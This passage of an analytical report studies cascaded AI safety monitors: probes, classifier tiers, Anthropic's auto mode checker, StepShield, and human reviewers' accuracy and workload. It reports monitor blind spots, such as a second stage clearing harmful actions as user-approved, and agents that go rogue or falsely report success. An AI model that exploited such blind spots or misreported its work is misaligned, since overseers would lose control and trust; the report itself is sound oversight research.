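| Gemini probe | About 8% of requests | As low as 1/50 | Test sets |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 5.5% of conversations | About 1/40 | Production traffic |
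| High-stakes probe | 40% in one example | 1/2 to 1/3 | Test sets |
| StepShield | 25.8% of steps | About 1/4 | Generated test runs |
| Auto mode | 8.5% of harmless actions | Not given | Employees' real actions |

The two figures for Gemini probably describe different settings. Sending 8% of requests to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, not a fiftieth, if those requests are of average length.

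### Where the savings come from

If the first checker costs c₁ per case, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e of all cases, then each case costs on average

c₁ + e·c₂.

The cost can't fall below c₁, no matter how little the first tier escalates. In an intermediate version of Anthropic's cascade, the first tier was a language model about a third as expensive as the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first tier accounted for 77% of it.

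The final version replaced that model with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of cases. By the formula, compute should fall from 0.43 to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. In an earlier Anthropic study, probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, which suggests why a probe can do this job.

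The final cascade's full saving, a factor of about 40, is relative to a single classifier that reads everything. A factor of three came from a newer, more efficient version of the second classifier, which has nothing to do with routing. The intermediate cascade contributed a factor of about 1.8, and the probe a factor of eight.

The cascade accounts for even less of the fall in refusals. Anthropic's first published system refused 0.38% of production traffic, and the final cascade refuses 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the single classifier that replaced it refused 0.038%. The final cascade refuses slightly more than the single classifier did, with a fortieth of the compute.

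Anthropic estimates that the cascade would add about 1% to the computing Claude Opus 4 uses. OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, according to SecurityWeek. The difference doesn't measure how much computing a probe saves, because the two systems do different jobs. Anthropic's cascade screens conversations on one subject, while OpenAI requires its monitoring when it trains and tests its more capable models with tools.

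### Why the number of escalations barely changed

Felicia and colleagues raised the share of runs in which the agent went rogue, meaning that it did something harmful outside its task, from 1% to 20%. The share of steps escalated rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. They explain that most of the steps the patterns can't confidently classify are harmless, so the escalation rate depends on how complicated the harmless code is.

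Their five results lie on a straight line, which makes it possible to work out the two rates behind them. The patterns escalate about 25% of steps in clean runs and 34.5% in rogue ones. The total is therefore

25% × (share of clean runs) + 34.5% × (share of rogue runs),

and it can't move far because the two rates are so close.

The steady workload here is a sign of a weak first tier, although it makes the second tier's cost easy to budget for. A better first tier might escalate 1% of harmless cases and 90% of harmful ones. It would then escalate 1.9% of all cases if 1% were harmful, and 18.8% if 20% were. The company could treat a sudden rise in escalations as a warning that its agents were misbehaving more often.

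In the invented firm, where one action in a thousand is harmful, even the better tier would give only a weak warning if the number of harmful actions doubled. The share of actions it escalates would rise from 1.09% to 1.18%.

### When a cascade judges better than its best checker

Kramár and colleagues compared their checkers by a weighted average of error rates. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions a weight of 2. The last weight is low because they consider an occasional false alarm acceptable on questions that so closely resemble attacks.

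By this measure, the probe had an error of 2.64% and Flash 2.04%. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash brought the error below that of either checker alone. This is possible because the two checkers have different weaknesses. The probe missed 2% of one set of disguised attacks and Flash missed 9%, while on another set the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%.

Widening the band past the best setting sent more requests to Flash and raised the error again. Each widening adds requests about which the probe is more confident, and Flash starts to replace right answers with wrong ones. The same effect made extra expert calls useless or harmful in the tests of Calibrate-Then-Delegate.

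The size of the improvement is uncertain. The error bars of most settings overlap, and Kramár and colleagues drew the curve by trying many thresholds on the test data, which may make the best one look slightly better than it is. An error near 2% is also a poor guide to performance on attacks, because ordinary traffic has so much weight in the calculation. Flash missed between 6% and 21% of the attacks in each of the five test sets.

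McKenzie and colleagues found that a cascade could do better than either of its checkers alone by averaging the probe's score with a small language model's, even when the language model was worse than the probe. But no cascade did better than the strongest language model, Llama-3.3-70B, did alone. A cascade using that model could only match its results for less money.

Anthropic's combined score works for a similar reason. The probe and the second classifier agree less closely than two ordinary classifiers do, so averaging their scores cancels more of the mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain dangerous information, a cascade of this kind let fewer through than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the computation. Hired testers found one serious gap in the final system in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in the intermediate version in 569,000. At the intermediate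 version's rate, they would have found about two in the final system, so the difference could be chance.

The StepShield cascade did much worse than its second tier. On 216 test runs, half of them rogue, the results were:

| Checker | Rogue runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Cascade | 75.9% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 95.4% | 5.6% |

The patterns decided about three-quarters of steps without consulting the model, and they often gave wrong answers with high confidence. Runs averaged about 13 steps, and one wrong flag at any step was enough to turn a clean run into a false alarm. Many of the cascade's flags on rogue runs were correct only by luck, because they came before the agent had done anything wrong. The cascade caught about 30% of rogue runs at the first harmful step or within three steps after it, while the model alone caught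 about 85%.

Felicia and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 steps at $0.30 with the model alone and about $0.08 with the cascade. If nearly all of the roughly 80 runs in those 1,000 steps are clean, the cascade saves about 22 cents but raises roughly 30 more false alarms, which would cost the invented firm about $600 to review. A company that budgets separately for checkers and reviewers could easily overlook this. *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (2025) found that jointly planning monitors and the interventions they trigger more than doubled the share of harmful outputs caught, compared with a naive baseline.

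The StepShield result depends heavily on the test set. In a set of 1,278 other runs, the cascade raised false alarms on 25.8% of the clean ones, compared with 36.4% for the model alone. But Felicia and colleagues had generated those runs from the same incident templates they used to develop the patterns, so the smaller set is the fairer test. A company that tests a cascade on the incidents its rules were written for would probably overestimate its performance too.

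A slower checker can find fewer failures than a faster one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for runs in which an agent reported success but had failed. A simple classifier based on word frequencies took about a thousandth of a second per run, and a language-model judge took four seconds. When each could flag 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so they still need a second check. Each method caught failures that the other missed, and a cascade that let this judge overrule the classifier would discard many of the false successes the classifier had found.

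### A second tier that can only clear flags

Both stages of auto mode receive the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker to approve something. Only the final instruction differs, telling the first stage to answer yes or no and lean towards blocking, and the second to reason carefully. Because the rest of the text is identical, the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

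| Test | Cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on employees' real actions | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real dangerous actions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on artificial data leaks | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Because the second stage can only clear flags, it adds its own misses to those of the first. If the first stage misses a share m₁ of dangerous actions and the second wrongly clears a share m₂ of those it receives, the share missed by the whole system is

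m₁ + (1 − m₁)·m₂.

This can never be lower than m₁. On the real actions, the second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the correct flags. On the artificial leaks, it cleared only 4% of the correct flags, possibly because sending secrets to a stranger is easier to recognise as wrong than being overzealous on the user's behalf. At the invented firm, a second stage with the rates measured on real actions would prevent about 8,100 wrongful blocks a day and let about ten more harmful actions through.

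On the 52 real actions, misses rose only from roughly three to nine. Those actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Misses also tripled on the artificial leaks, which are a larger sample.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the checker would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

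An upper threshold like the one in the Gemini cascade limits this kind of damage, because the second tier cannot clear the cases that the first tier scores highest. Auto mode's first stage has no such threshold because it outputs only yes or no.

Giving a checker better information can reduce misses without adding a tier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and Anthropic then gave the checker more context, such as whether a code repository was public. In Anthropic's figures from August 2026, misses on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version missed, but it also missed about 2% of the attacks the old version caught.

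When the checker blocks an action, the agent may ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code automatically goes back to asking the user to approve actions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the chance of three unrelated false alarms in a row is about 1 in 16 million. Most of these automatic handovers should therefore involve an agent that keeps trying something the checker blocks, or a task whose harmless actions the checker keeps misclassifying. A dangerous action that the second stage clears doesn't reach a person by either route, because both begin with a block.

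### From a good ranking to a working threshold

A checker can rank cases well and still fail at the threshold a company needs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Its AUROC was 0.922, so it ranked a harmful case above a harmless one 92% of the time. At a threshold chosen to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 harmful cases.

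The two results are compatible. If every harmful case scored above 92% of harmless cases and below the other 8%, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that flagged only 5% of harmless cases would catch no harmful ones. The study was meant to include at least 40 harmful cases and reports its result as inconclusive. It also found that thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19% to 20% on new data, which would roughly double the load on the next tier.

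Setting a threshold for a low false-alarm rate takes many harmless examples. On a second benchmark, the study had only 23 independent ones. A checker that raised no false alarms on 23 cases could still have a true rate as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 10% would take 29 cases with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000.

These have to be separate tasks, because steps within one task resemble each other. A false-alarm rate per step also understates the rate per task. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a clean 20-step task would have an 18% chance of at least one.

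McKenzie and colleagues avoided fixed thresholds because the probe's scores were poorly calibrated. Instead, they escalated the cases whose scores ranked nearest the middle of each batch. This suits their test sets, where half of the conversations were high-stakes and the boundary between high-stakes and other conversations fell in the middle of the ranking. At the invented firm, escalating the middle 40% would send 40,000 actions to the second checker each day, almost all of them harmless. Most of the 100 harmful actions would probably rank near the top, so the second checker would not see them.

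Thresholds can also fail when the cases change form. Kramár and colleagues trained a standard probe on short requests, and it missed 88% of attacks placed in very long ones. A redesigned probe trained on the same short requests missed 3% of these attacks. It looks for the short stretch of text with the highest score.

### What is known from production

Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's final cascade on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, meaning the system gave verdicts without acting on them. For every 100,000 conversations, the probe escalated about 5,500 to the second tier, which flagged about 50. Blocking on the probe alone at the same threshold would have interrupted about 110 times as many conversations.

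Evidence from auto mode in use is more limited. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, which makes auto mode the default for its engineers, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action. This figure roughly indicates how often users notice the checker, but not how often it was right.

OpenAI has also added tiers to its products. *Path to Astra* reports that since GPT-5.6 the company's safeguards against cyber abuse have included classifiers that read the model's activations. According to the security company NeuralTrust, these classifiers can pause a reply while a separate check decides whether to block it. NeuralTrust also describes a second cascade that covers every conversation, in which a fast classifier picks out those about biology or cybersecurity and a reasoning model then judges them. Unlike a probe for harm, this topic filter escalates harmless biology questions on purpose.

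*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents reviews each session after it ends. This lets the checker see everything the agent did before judging any of it, and nobody has to wait for a verdict, but the monitor can't block actions during the session.

The production figures cover escalations, blocks and computing costs. The miss rates all come from cases already labelled harmful, because a harmful case that a cascade clears in production looks just like a harmless one.

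## How well do human reviewers judge the cases that reach them?

Most of the thresholds for the invented firm assume that its reviewers recognise 80% of harmful actions. Real people's results vary widely. In the studies below, people refused 14% of dangerous commands in one experiment and found 88% of cancers in another. Their success depended partly on what they were reviewing and how often it was harmful.

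### When people approve every action

Anthropic tested the arrangement that auto mode replaced, in which a person approves each action. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

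The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one side stopped, and the other counts follow from those:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these testers had checked every command the classifier allowed, the share of commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too.

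Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, some of the drop could come from differences between the testers who saw the command early and those who saw it late.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and it gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier. A checker that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test. The classifier's 0.4% false-alarm rate on employees' real actions suggests that it doesn't block everything, but that figure comes from a different set of actions. The testers also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs.

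People with their own code at stake don't seem much more careful, though. Claude Code users approved 97% of prompts, and 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

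The experiment is strong evidence against using people as the first tier, where they see everything, but much weaker evidence about reviewers who see only a filtered few cases. The testers were trying to finish a coding task, the prompts interrupted them, and almost every prompt was harmless. A reviewer at the top of a cascade has no other task, and at the invented firm nearly half of the cases that reach the reviewer are harmful. Claude Code's users also respond differently depending on the question, rejecting 39% of the plans it proposes but 3% of permission prompts, although rejecting a plan may just mean preferring another one.

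### When people read an agent's record

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied slower, more careful review in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web for its user and shows a trace of its plan, actions and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

In the first, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and several had doubts that they didn't follow up. One saw that the agent wasn't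 using the official website but trusted it anyway.

The second study kept the full trace available but added one of three summaries, and asked whether a finished answer was correct:

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

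Each summary format was used with different tasks, so the format can't account for the whole gap. But the participants' explanations suggest that the format contributed. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows that the agent visited the right kind of page, but not that it misread the page.

The third study tested a new interface that linked each checklist item to its evidence in the trace. Participants judged four answers with the new interface and four with the old, and half of the answers were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people.

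The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. Participants were faster at finding the errors they caught, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. Reviewers would probably say that such a tool helped them, so a company would have to test them on cases with known answers to find out whether they catch more errors.

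If the invented firm's reviewers recognised harmful actions as often as these participants recognised wrong answers (13 in 24), the firm would stop about 44 of its 100 harmful actions a day instead of 65. The study was small and used wrong admission prices rather than harmful actions, so its result is only a reason to doubt the assumed 80% recognition rate.

### Automation bias and fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe two related problems. People agree with an AI's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own, and those who approve prompt after prompt stop paying attention to what they are approving. They also argue that long use of AI weakens the skills reviewers need. This is a position paper that draws on other people's studies,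 many of them from outside AI monitoring.

Reviewers can trust a checker too much or too little. Some of the best measurements of this come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Even doctors trained in the limits of AI followed bad advice. In a randomised trial of difficult diagnoses, however, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access must have ignored much of the model's correct advice or never asked for it. Giving reviewers a more accurate checker therefore doesn't automatically make their judgments more accurate.

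The evidence on lost skill is more limited. One study found that after doctors had used AI routinely in colonoscopies, the share of colonoscopies done without AI in which they found an adenoma, a type of growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was a simple before-and-after comparison, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

In a cascade, the effect of automation bias depends on what the reviewer sees. The reviewer receives only flagged cases, so the errors of someone who defers to the flag will mostly be wrongful blocks. But if the reviewer also sees the checker's reasoning for why the user probably agreed to the action, deferring to it produces misses. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in auto mode involved wrongly concluding that the user had agreed. Reviewers can guard against this by recording a first verdict before they see the checker's explanation,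 though this takes some time per case.

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent when it is nearly always right. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment could be due to fatigue or to this kind of complacency, since a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

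### People miss more when there is less to find

Psychologists have studied this expectation for two decades in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the original experiment in 2005. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of them did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same pattern in baggage images, mammograms and driving hazards.

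Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. Half of these showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that the share of scans with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

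The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. In the session, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

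The low-prevalence effect seems to arise mainly because people demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which suggests publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

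*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for the misses, based on an experiment with 60 people. If that explanation is right, shorter shifts might help even where prevalence stays low.

It is uncertain how strongly the effect applies to people reading agent logs. Caruso and colleagues found it was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, which monitoring reviewers rarely do. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead count more things as targets when real ones become rare. Judging whether a command was authorised may be more like those tasks than like searching a picture.

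People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of the game Airport Scanner found 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If half of a reviewer's cases are harmful but nearly all of those are data leaks, the reviewer could therefore still overlook sabotage.

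### Why filtering can make reviewers more accurate

Filtering gives reviewers more time for each case. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the invented firm's staff can review 200 cases a day. If they had to review all 100,000 actions, they would have only 1.2 seconds for each. Filtering also changes how much evidence reviewers should demand, which would matter even if they had unlimited time.

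Suppose a reviewer notices something odd about an action. Let R be how many times likelier that observation is for a harmful action than for a harmless one. With p as the prevalence in the reviewer's pile, B as the cost of a wrongful block and M as the cost of a miss, the reviewer should block the action when

R > (1 − p)B / (pM).

B is $200 and M is $10,000. In unfiltered traffic, where p is 0.1%, R must be above 20 to justify blocking an action. In the pile that reaches the firm's reviewers, where p is about 45%, R only needs to be above 1/40. An observation with R between 1/40 and 20 should therefore lead a reviewer to clear an action in unfiltered traffic but block it in the review pile.

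The table applies this rule to a reviewer with an AUROC of 0.92, assuming that the strength of the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for harmful and harmless cases:

| What the reviewer reads | Prevalence | Harmful actions recognised | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 0.1% | 31% | 0.6% |
| First checker's flags | 1.8% | 83% | 15% |
| Second checker's flags | 45% | 99.8% | 80% |

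The reviewer's ability is the same in every row. The share of harm recognised improves, but the share of all cases judged correctly does not, because the reviewer also blocks far more harmless actions. In the last row the reviewer blocks nearly everything, which fits the earlier finding that the firm would do better to block all 181 cases without review.

Real people adjust much less than this. If the firm's reviewers behaved like the radiologists in the clinic, they would recognise 57 of the 81 harmful actions that reach them and wrongly block 20 harmless ones. If they behaved like the radiologists in the session, they would recognise 71 and wrongly block 27. Catching about 14 more harmful actions would be worth more than $140,000 a day, and wrongly blocking seven more harmless ones would cost $1,400.

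That gain depends on the cases being equally difficult after filtering. They were for the radiologists, who read the same scans twice. In a cascade, the harmless actions that reach reviewers are harder to clear than ordinary ones. The harmful actions may be easier to recognise than average, since both checkers flagged them, but if the first checker blocks the most blatant attacks, reviewers won't see the easiest harmful cases. A company would have to measure its reviewers' accuracy on escalated cases to find out which effect is larger.

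### Planted test cases

A company can also raise prevalence by adding harmful cases of its own. Many countries require this in airport security, where the Threat Image Projection system inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags. Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results are too low have to retrain.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted cases also help people find real ones. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and showed students where the T was after each one. Students found more of the real Ts in this version, and false alarms did not rise. In a later experiment with two possible targets, planted cases raised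 the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

Eye tracking in that experiment showed that students looked earlier at items that resembled the target they had seen most often in the planted displays, but didn't search more of the display. When the planted displays contained only one of the two targets, students got no better at finding the other. A company that plants only data leaks should therefore not expect its reviewers to get better at noticing sabotage.

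The 50 planted displays raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%, but they took up a sixth of the students' work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in earlier experiments, bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased false alarms as well as catches. The type of feedback may also matter. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on planted cases, whereas telling people each time they correctly find nothing seems to worsen the low-prevalence effect.

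The invented firm's reviewers don't need planted cases to stay alert, because nearly half of what they read is harmful. Planting would help more when they audit a sample of actions the checkers had cleared, where only about one in 5,000 is harmful. If a quarter of the sample were planted, reviewers would have a reason to keep looking, but only 150 of the 200 cases they can read each day would be real.

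Planted cases can also measure how well reviewers perform without changing how they behave. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals use their method for routine audits, since no radiologist reported recognising an inserted scan. An audit should plant only a few cases, so that the problems reviewers are looking for stay about as rare as usual. Keeping reviewers alert takes many more planted cases, and results gathered under those conditions would overstate how well reviewers do without them.

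### A trial of AI triage in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested tiered review in breast cancer screening. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the suspicious areas the software had marked.

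| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported the 44% fall in readings. Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer dangerous ones got through, so the most important result was the later one on interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported a rate 12% lower with AI support, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to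 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The result met that test but did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the total numbers were small, at 82 interval cancers against 93, and that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Overdiagnosis would raise the share of cancers found at screening without helping anyone.

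For monitoring, the trial is good evidence that a risk score can direct scarce expert attention without an obvious loss of safety. Its results don't separate the effect of routing from the effect of the marks on the images. The trial also tested a more cautious form of routing than most cascades use, because the software never closed a case and at least one human read every mammogram.

That reader was probably essential. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the software version used in MASAI with a newer one on past screenings. The older version gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. For the newer version, the figures were 94% and 45%. With the older version, clearing every scan below the top score without a human reader would have missed about one in eight of the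 cancers that radiologists found.

Reviewing agent logs also differs from reading mammograms in two ways. Sánchez's review found that AI support helped doctors with narrow detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. Recognising a password in an outgoing message is a narrow detection task. Deciding whether a long series of reasonable-looking steps went beyond what the user wanted is much more like diagnosis, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people were poor at a similar judgment even with help. A hospital also learns within two years about many of the cancers it missed, when the patients fall ill, but a company may never learn that its reviewers cleared a harmful action.

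## How should thresholds change when reviewers are few and cases queue?

The thresholds so far count each review at its wage cost of $20, which is right only while reviewers have time to spare. Once reviewers are fully occupied, sending up one case means that another goes unreviewed, so the cost of a review has to include what the other review would have achieved. The amount added to the wage is a shadow price, which is what the firm would gain, after paying the wage, from being able to do one more review.

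Suppose the invented firm's shadow price is $80, so that a review costs $100 in all. Putting $100 in place of $20 in the formulas for the two thresholds gives

lower threshold = 100 / (0.8 × 10,000) = 1.25%

upper threshold = (200 − 100) / 2,200, or about 4.5%.

The band was 0.25% to 8.2% when reviewers had spare time. The firm now lets more of the doubtful cases through and blocks more of them without a review. At both edges of the new band, a review saves $100. A case at 1.25% has an expected cost of $125 if it goes through, and a reviewer would prevent 80% of that, or $100.

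The firm can find the shadow price by raising it until the cases left in the band fit the reviewers' available time. If 700 cases a day fall in the original band and 200 fall between 1.25% and 4.5%, the shadow price is $80 when reviewers can read 200 cases a day. When a review costs about $157 in all, the band shrinks to a point at about 2%, the firm's single threshold without reviewers, and no case is worth reviewing at a higher cost.

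*Queue & AI* (2026), a model of people checking AI drafts, shows the same pattern. Its threshold for review rises when reviewing one case delays others more, and falls when errors do more harm or reviews catch more of them.

A shadow price that stays high is also a reason to hire. At $80, an additional review would cost the firm $20 and save it $100. The narrower band is the best response to a shortage of reviewers, but letting the shortage continue is a mistake if the firm could easily end it.

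### Which cases people should see

The band applies when a checker can block an action by itself. Some companies may not allow that, and a monitor that reviews sessions only after they end, like OpenAI's, can't block actions. If only a person can block, an unreviewed case goes through however suspicious it looks. The table shows how much a review saves the invented firm under each policy, before subtracting the reviewer's wage.

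| Probability of harm | Checkers may block | Only a person may block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $40 | $40 |
| 2% | $156 | $160 |
| 10% | −$20 | $800 |
| 50% | −$900 | $4,000 |

Where checkers may block, reviews are most valuable near 2%, because the firm is least sure there what to do without one. At 50%, a review makes the outcome worse, because blocking does little damage and the reviewer would wrongly clear one harmful case in five. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) proves a similar result for a limited screening budget. The best cases to screen form a band around the cut-off that the algorithm would use alone, and the band shrinks to that cut-off as the budget falls to zero.

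When only a person may block, the saving from review keeps rising with the probability of harm, so reviewers should start with the highest scores. The invented firm does this with its 181 cases, nearly half of which are harmful. Letting only a person block also makes reviewers' time much more valuable. If they are so busy that a case with a 10% chance of harm goes unread, the shadow price is $780.

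The rule of taking the highest scores first follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics. The lemma uses a case's likelihood ratio, L, which is how many times more likely its features are among harmful cases than among harmless ones. Among tests that may flag only a limited share of harmless cases, the one that catches the largest number of harmful cases flags every case with L above some cut-off.

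*Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) gives a short proof that compares this test with another. The other test has to leave out some cases above the cut-off and add others from below it. The cases it leaves out contain more harmful cases per harmless case than the ones it adds, so it can't catch more harmful cases in total.

Reviewers' time limits the total number of cases they read, harmful and harmless combined, but this doesn't change the ranking. Suppose the 200 cases with the highest L contain, on average, 82 harmful cases and 118 harmless ones. A different set of 200 that averaged more than 82 harmful cases would average fewer than 118 harmless ones, which the lemma rules out. Ranking cases by L is the same as ranking them by a calibrated score, because the odds of harm are the prevalence odds multiplied by L.

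When more cases tie at the cut-off than reviewers have time for, reviewers should read a random sample of the tied cases. If 150 cases score above 5% and 500 score exactly 5%, reviewers with time for 200 should read the 150 and a random tenth of the 500. This follows the version of the lemma in *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), in which the test flags tied cases at random, with just enough probability to use up the budget. Language models that report only a few round numbers will produce many such ties.

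*A Partial-Matching Proof of the Neyman–Pearson Lemma* (2026) shows that a test that is best for a fixed penalty per false alarm is also best for a fixed limit on false alarms, if it uses the whole limit. When the penalty is zero, the test may leave some of the limit unused. A company can therefore set either a penalty or a daily quota and get the same rule when the quota is full, but requiring reviewers to fill the quota on quiet days wastes their time.

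Reviewers should take the highest-scoring cases first only if all cases have equal stakes, take equally long to review and are equally easy to judge. Otherwise, they should start with the cases where review prevents the most harm per minute. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) proves a result of the same form, that the best selection under a budget ranks cases by the ratio of the budget each one uses to the benefit it brings.

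Suppose a possible database leak has a 2% chance of being real, would cost $100,000 if it were, and takes 40 minutes to review. A possible file deletion has a 30% chance of being real, would cost $1,000, and takes five minutes. If reviewers recognise 80% of real incidents of either kind, reviewing the leak prevents $1,600 of harm on average and reviewing the deletion prevents $240. Per minute of review, that is $40 for the leak and $48 for the deletion, so a team with a long list of such deletions should review the deletions first.

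### Why waiting times rise so steeply

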